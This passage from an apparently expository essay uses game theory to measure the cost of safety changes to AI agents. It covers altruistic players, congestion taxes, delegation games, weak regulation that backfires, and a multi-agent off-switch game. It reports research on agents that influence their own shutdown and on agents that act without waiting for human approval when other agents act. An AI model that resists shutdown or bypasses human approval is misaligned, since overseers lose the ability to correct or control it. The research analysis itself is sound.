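If two actions leave the chances of victory the same, a sensible agent takes the one with the higher average, so it prefers the second row to the first and the fourth to the third. If one action yields more than another whichever side wins, an agent that doesn't care who wins should prefer it, so it prefers the third row to the second and the first to the fourth. These four preferences form a cycle, so no agent with consistent preferences can have them all. Similar examples exist for any event, including shutdown, and for any utility function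 that isn't constant.

The agent must therefore either give up some utility to influence the event or sometimes take a worse bet. If a bonus makes the agent plan as if Northland will win, it takes the first row and earns 0.1 on average instead of 0.8, a cost ratio of 8. If the courier were more persuasive and Northland's chance fell to 0.1%, the ratio would be about 900.

Thornley has also explored dropping the assumption that the agent can compare any two options. The agent would still prefer more facts to fewer in runs of equal length, but it would have no preference between runs of different lengths, so it would have no reason to give up facts to change when it is shut down. This could also lose a lot of utility. An agent with no preference between a short run that finds 4 facts and a long run that finds 1,000 may choose either, and if it chooses the short one, the ratio of the facts it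 could have found to the facts it finds is 250.

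## Several agents modified at once

Except for the cautious drivers, the agents discussed so far were modified while their environment stayed the same. When several agents share an environment, the best choice for each depends on what the others do. A modification that doesn't reduce utility when one agent has it can therefore reduce it greatly when every agent does. These situations are games with several players, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability apply to them directly.

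### Players who care about one another

One way to make an agent less harmful is to have it count the costs that fall on others. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, studied players who each minimise

(1 − α) · own cost + α · social cost,

where α is 0 for a selfish player and 1 for a fully altruistic one. The social cost is still the sum of the players' own costs, so altruism changes what players choose but not how the outcome is scored.

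If everybody else's choices are fixed, a fully altruistic player can't do any damage, because it picks whatever makes the total lowest. But in affine congestion games where all players have the same α, the price of anarchy is exactly

(5 + 4α)/(2 + α).

This bound on the price of anarchy is 2.5 for selfish players, 2.8 for α = 0.5 and 3 for fully altruistic players, so the guarantee gets worse as the players become more altruistic.

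A variant of the three-player game that reached 5/2 also reaches 3. As before, player i can take either the pair gᵢ and hᵢ, or the next player's g together with both of the other players' h's. Each user of a g pays the number of players using it, but each user of an h now pays twice that number. If everyone takes the pair, each player's cost is 1 + 2 = 3, for a total of 9. If everyone takes the larger set, each h has two users and each player's cost is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, for a total of 27.

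Suppose everyone has the larger set and one player switches to the pair. That player's cost falls from 9 to 8, but the other players' costs rise by 1 in total, so the social cost stays at 27. A selfish player would switch. The other two would then gain by following, and each player would end up with a cost of 3. A fully altruistic player has no reason to switch, because the social cost would not fall, so altruism keeps the players in the worse arrangement.

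A short calculation shows that fully altruistic players can't do worse than 3. For simplicity, let each user of a resource pay its number of users, since Chen and colleagues show that other affine costs reduce to this case. A resource with x users then adds x² to the social cost. One more user would raise this by 2x + 1, and one fewer would lower it by 2x − 1. Let x be the number of users at an equilibrium and y the number in the best outcome. No player can lower the total by switching alone to their part of the best outcome. Adding up this condition over all players gives

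Σ [y(2x + 1) − x(2x − 1)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the resources. If a player would keep a resource, the sum counts them as leaving and rejoining it, which only makes the sum larger. For whole numbers x and y, each term is at most 3y² − x². The sum of x² is therefore at most 3 times the sum of y², which is the bound.

The guarantee is weaker still when players differ. Chen and colleagues prove a bound of 7 when some players are fully altruistic and others are selfish, although the true worst case may be lower.

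When players split the cost of shared links, altruism can remove the bound altogether. Suppose ten fully altruistic players share a link that costs 1,000,000, although another link between the same points costs 1. If one player moved to the cheaper link, the total would rise by 1, because the other nine would still need the expensive one. So nobody moves, and the group pays a million times as much as necessary. With n players and α below 1, the price of anarchy is n/(1 − α).

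Altruism improves the best equilibrium. Fully altruistic players never want to leave the planner's optimum, because no move can lower the total, so their price of stability is 1. Altruism also improves the worst equilibrium in some games, such as those where each player picks one of several parallel links.

| Game and measure | Selfish | α = 0.5 | Fully altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine congestion game, price of anarchy | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
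| Affine congestion game, upper bound on the price of stability | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| n players sharing the price of links, price of anarchy | n | 2n | Unbounded |
| Parallel links with affine costs and no randomising, price of anarchy | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

If players on parallel links may randomise, the price of anarchy is at least 2 at every level of altruism.

The size of the players also matters. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) cites earlier work showing that with infinitely many tiny players, the price of anarchy falls as altruism rises. With such players and delays of the form ax + b, the total delay is a convex function of the traffic, so if no small shift of traffic lowers it, no large one does either. The three-player game stays at the worse outcome because each player is a third of the traffic, and reaching the better outcome requires several of them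 to move.

### Improving the worst equilibrium or the best one

A designer can also change the players' incentives by taxing each resource. If the players are programs, the tax can be an extra term in their objectives. In *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games* (2023), Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden considered rules that set each resource's tax using only that resource's cost function. Their social cost excludes the taxes.

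One such rule is the marginal-cost tax, which charges each user for the extra cost they impose on the resource's other users. The tax gives users the same incentives as full altruism, so the price of anarchy in affine congestion games is again 3. The other figures in the table come from Chandan and colleagues.

| Rule for affine congestion games | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|
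| No tax | 2.5 | 1.577 |
| Tax with the lowest price of anarchy | 2.012 | 2.012 |
| Marginal-cost tax | 3 | 1 |

The tax that most improves the guarantee for the worst equilibrium makes the guarantee for the best one worse than with no tax. Chandan and colleagues proved that the two guarantees are equal under this tax whenever costs are convex and never fall as the number of users rises. Their proof uses a game whose only equilibrium puts every user on one resource, so the best and worst equilibria are the same. The best outcome would spread some of the users out. Without taxes, any affine game whose worst equilibrium has 5/2 times the lowest possible cost also has an equilibrium that achieves the lowest cost.

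Some taxes lower one ratio without raising the other. One keeps the price of anarchy at 2.5 while lowering the price of stability to at most 1.418. Another keeps the price of stability at 1.577 and lowers the price of anarchy to at most 2.381. With costs of degree 4, a tax can cut the price of anarchy from about 268 to 89 without raising the price of stability. But no tax rule of this kind minimizes both ratios. A designer who can start all the agents at a good outcome might choose the marginal-cost tax, while one who can't might prefer the tax with ratios of 2.012.

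### Agents that work for different people

Agents often act for separate people or companies, called principals, whose interests conflict. Sourbut and colleagues call this a delegation game. Each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. They score the outcome by the principals' average utility.

Suppose two delivery companies' programs share a junction. If both give way, each company delivers 100 parcels. If only one pushes in, its company delivers 101 and the other delivers none. If both push in, the junction jams and each company delivers 1. Each program does better by pushing in whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to push in. This loss occurs even though each program has exactly the same objective as its company and chooses perfectly. Sourbut and colleagues proved that such a loss can come arbitrarily close to the whole range of possible welfare.

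They use four measures, each between 0 and 1, to separate the causes of a loss:

- Individual alignment is how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's, after normalising both utility functions.
- Individual capability is how close an agent comes to its best response to what the other agents do.
- Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are to one another's.
- Collective capability is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome the agents manage to close by cooperating.

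Their main theorem bounds the principals' loss of average utility by

M + r · [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − c)(w* − w₀)] + R.

M grows with the misalignment between agents and principals. The factor r converts the agents' utility scale to the principals', w* is the agents' highest possible average utility, and w₀ is their average utility at the worst equilibrium. Their lowest possible average utility when each makes mistakes of a given size is w_ε, and c is their collective capability. The remainder R is zero if every agent's utility scale has the same ratio to its principal's.

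At the junction, the programs are perfectly aligned with their companies and make no mistakes, so only the cooperation term remains, and the bound is (1 − c) · (100 − 1) parcels per company. With c = 0, the bound is 99, exactly the loss. If the programs can make binding agreements to take turns, c is 1 and the companies lose nothing.

A safety modification can lower c even if it doesn't affect an agent acting alone. Suppose a regulator forbids agreements between programs to prevent collusion. A program that has the junction to itself loses nothing, but when two programs meet there, each company's deliveries fall from 100 to 1.

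Nearly identical preferences aren't enough to prevent this. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it gets 2 extra and the other gets 2 less. If they name the same number, both receive it. The players' payoffs never differ by more than 4, so their preferences are nearly identical. But each player does better by naming one less than the other, unless the other has named 2. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to name 2, which gives them 2 each when they could have had 100 each. Sourbut and colleagues proved that the loss can approach the whole range even as collective alignment approaches 1.

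Small mistakes can also add up. On a single-lane road with 100 trucks, each truck might get almost all of its utility from the other 99 not breaking down, and only a little from its own reliability. If each truck breaks down 5% of the time, it loses only 5% of the utility its own choices can affect. But the chance that none of the other 99 breaks down is 0.95^99, or about 0.6%. The theorem accounts for this loss in the term w₀ − w_ε, which can be almost the whole range of welfare.

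Sourbut and colleagues tested the theorem on small random games with about ten outcomes. They varied one measure at a time, holding the others at 0.9, and generated 25 games for each setting. The principals' average utility rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to coordination being easy in small games. The bounds were looser in larger games, where a designer would need them most.

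### When waiting depends on what others do

An agent that waits for human approval may stop waiting if it expects another agent to act first. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extended the off-switch game to two agents, and *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studied a more general version. In the latter's main example, two countries' programs detect a threat to undersea cables. Each program can act immediately, wait for its government's approval or switch off. The table gives the first program's payoff, then the second's.

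| | Second acts | Second waits | Second is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| First waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| First is off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

With the other program off, a program gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so each would wait if alone. Both waiting is an equilibrium in which each program gets 6. But if one program expects the other to act, it gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting, so both acting is also an equilibrium. The price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 2. The governments have also lost their say in what happens, which neither ratio measures.

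Agrawal and colleagues chose these payoffs to illustrate the point, but they also proved a general condition under which agents still wait. In their model, both agents receive the same payoff, and a human with a limited ability to choose well decides for any agent that waits. If the value of the two agents' actions together is the sum of their separate values, an agent that would wait if it were the only agent will also wait whatever the other does, because the other agent adds the same amount to the payoff whether the first waits or not.

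This can fail if the actions interact. Suppose an agent's estimate of its action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and that β, the noise in the human's decisions, is also 1. The agent then waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range, it is confident enough to expect more harm from the human's mistakes than benefit from the human's knowledge. Two agents with μ = 0.4 would each wait if the other weren't there. But if acting together adds a bonus of 0.15, each agent's action is worth 0.55 on average once the other has acted, so it is an equilibrium for both to act without permission.

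Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the guarantee for added values is fragile. Its fragility depends on how close the agents are to the edge of the range. With μ = 0.2, the same bonus raises the value only to 0.35, and the agents still wait.

### Competing with unmodified agents

Often only some of the agents in a market are modified. Suppose a customer awards a contract each day to whichever of two delivery companies has the better plan. Each company's plan delivers 100 parcels, so each company wins half the contracts. One company then makes its program safer, and each of its plans now delivers 95 parcels. If utility is measured by parcels per plan, the ratio of the company's utility before the change to its utility after is 100/95, or about 1.05. But the company never wins another contract, so if utility is measured by contracts won, the ratio has no finite value.

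Luck softens the effect. In the table, the number of parcels each plan delivers varies independently around its average, following a normal distribution.

| Standard deviation in parcels | Contracts the safer company wins | Cost ratio in contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No finite value |
| 1 | 0.02% | About 2,500 |
| 5 | 24% | 2.1 |
| 20 | 43% | 1.16 |

A bound on how much worse an agent's plans become therefore does not bound what its owner loses, which also depends on how sharply rewards rise for being slightly better than a rival. If both companies make the same change, each wins half the contracts, as before, and the ratio in contracts is 1. But without an agreement or a rule, either company could then win every contract by undoing the change.

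But a rule that covers only some of the parties can make things worse. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In the simplest version of the model, the builder first raises the system's safety to b, at a cost of b². The adapter then raises it further to s, at a cost of (s − b)². The product earns revenue equal to s. Suppose the companies split this revenue equally.

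Without regulation, each company raises safety by 0.25, the point at which a further increase would cost as much as the company's half of the extra revenue. Safety reaches 0.5, and each company's profit is 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the adapter's product to have a safety of at least 0.49. The product already meets this standard, but the rule lets the builder skip safety work entirely, because the adapter would then have to bring the product up to the standard alone.

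| | No rule | Adapter must reach 0.49 | Builder must reach 0.5 and adapter 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's contribution to safety | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Builder's profit | 0.1875 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Adapter's profit | 0.1875 | 0.0049 | 0.25 |

Safety falls slightly, but the adapter loses nearly all its profit, giving a cost ratio of about 38. At a required level of 0.5, the adapter's profit would be zero. Safety falls most, by a quarter, when the required level is just above 0.375, the point at which doing nothing becomes worthwhile for the builder.

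Laufer and colleagues proved that for any split of the revenue that gives each company a share, some rule of this kind backfires. They also proved that suitable rules for both companies raise safety and both companies' profits, as in the last column. Both can profit because each would like the other to do more for safety, and the rules commit them both to doing so.

These results assume that costs rise with the square of the improvement, that the builder moves first, and that customers pay more for safer products. In a version where the companies also invest in performance, some rules backfired in numerical examples. A rule can't backfire if it requires at least as much safety as the product would have without the rule.

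### Whether agents reach the worst case

Piliouras and colleagues show how much the price of anarchy depends on the choice of zero. They also argue that learning players often won't end up at the worst equilibrium and may instead do something much worse.

One example is the three-player game that reaches 5/2, where players at the bad equilibrium lose nothing by switching. The altruists' version with a ratio of 3 has the same weakness. If one player tries the pair even occasionally, the others can lower the expected total cost by switching too, and play moves towards the best outcome. A slight change to the costs can make players strictly prefer to stay at such an equilibrium, but Piliouras and colleagues argue that learning will then reach it from only a negligible share of starting points.

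Many bad equilibria don't depend on ties. At the junction, pushing in is better for each program whatever the other does, so learning leads to the jam. In the example with a link that costs 1,000,000, the total cost strictly rises if only one altruist leaves that link. If each of the ten players starts out choosing the expensive link more than about 82% of the time, gradual learning leads them all to it. Agents that start from an existing bad arrangement could easily be above that threshold.

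The other half of the criticism concerns learners that overshoot, like the traffic that swings between two identical roads. Suppose each road's delay is x⁴ when a fraction x of the traffic uses it. Every day, drivers multiply each road's share of the traffic by e^(−a · yesterday's delay), where a measures how strongly they react, then rescale the shares to add up to 1. An even split is both the equilibrium and the best outcome, with a delay of 1/16 on each road.

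If a is above 8, traffic that starts even slightly off balance never settles at the even split. With a = 10, about 99.2% of drivers take one road one day and the other road the next. The average delay is 0.96, which is 15 times the optimum, and the ratio approaches 16 as a grows. The price of anarchy for delays of this degree is only 2.15.

These drivers' behavior doesn't contradict the smoothness bound, because their regret never fades. A driver who always took the same road would have an average delay of about 0.48, half that of the others. With a = 4, the traffic would settle quickly if it started close to an even split. Piliouras and colleagues accept that small enough steps restore convergence, but object that the right step depends on the number of drivers and the steepness of the delays, which real drivers don't know. A designer who sets the learning rule for a fleet of programs has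 more control, although demand may still change after the programs are running.

Piliouras and colleagues constructed learning rules under which every player's regret vanishes, even though in every round each player picks an option that is worse than some other option whatever the other players do. The better option changes from round to round, so no single fixed choice would have served a player better over all the rounds.

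Worst-case bounds are useful because they cover all of this behaviour without anyone having to predict it. A designer rarely knows how other people's agents learn or where they will start, and an average over starting points is only as reliable as the guess about which ones are likely. Chen and colleagues proved that their bounds for altruistic players also hold for any sequence of play in which regret fades, provided that regret is measured by the costs the players actually minimise. Operators can sometimes check that condition from their own records. On the two roads, two days of data would show that drivers who never switched had half the average delay of those who did.
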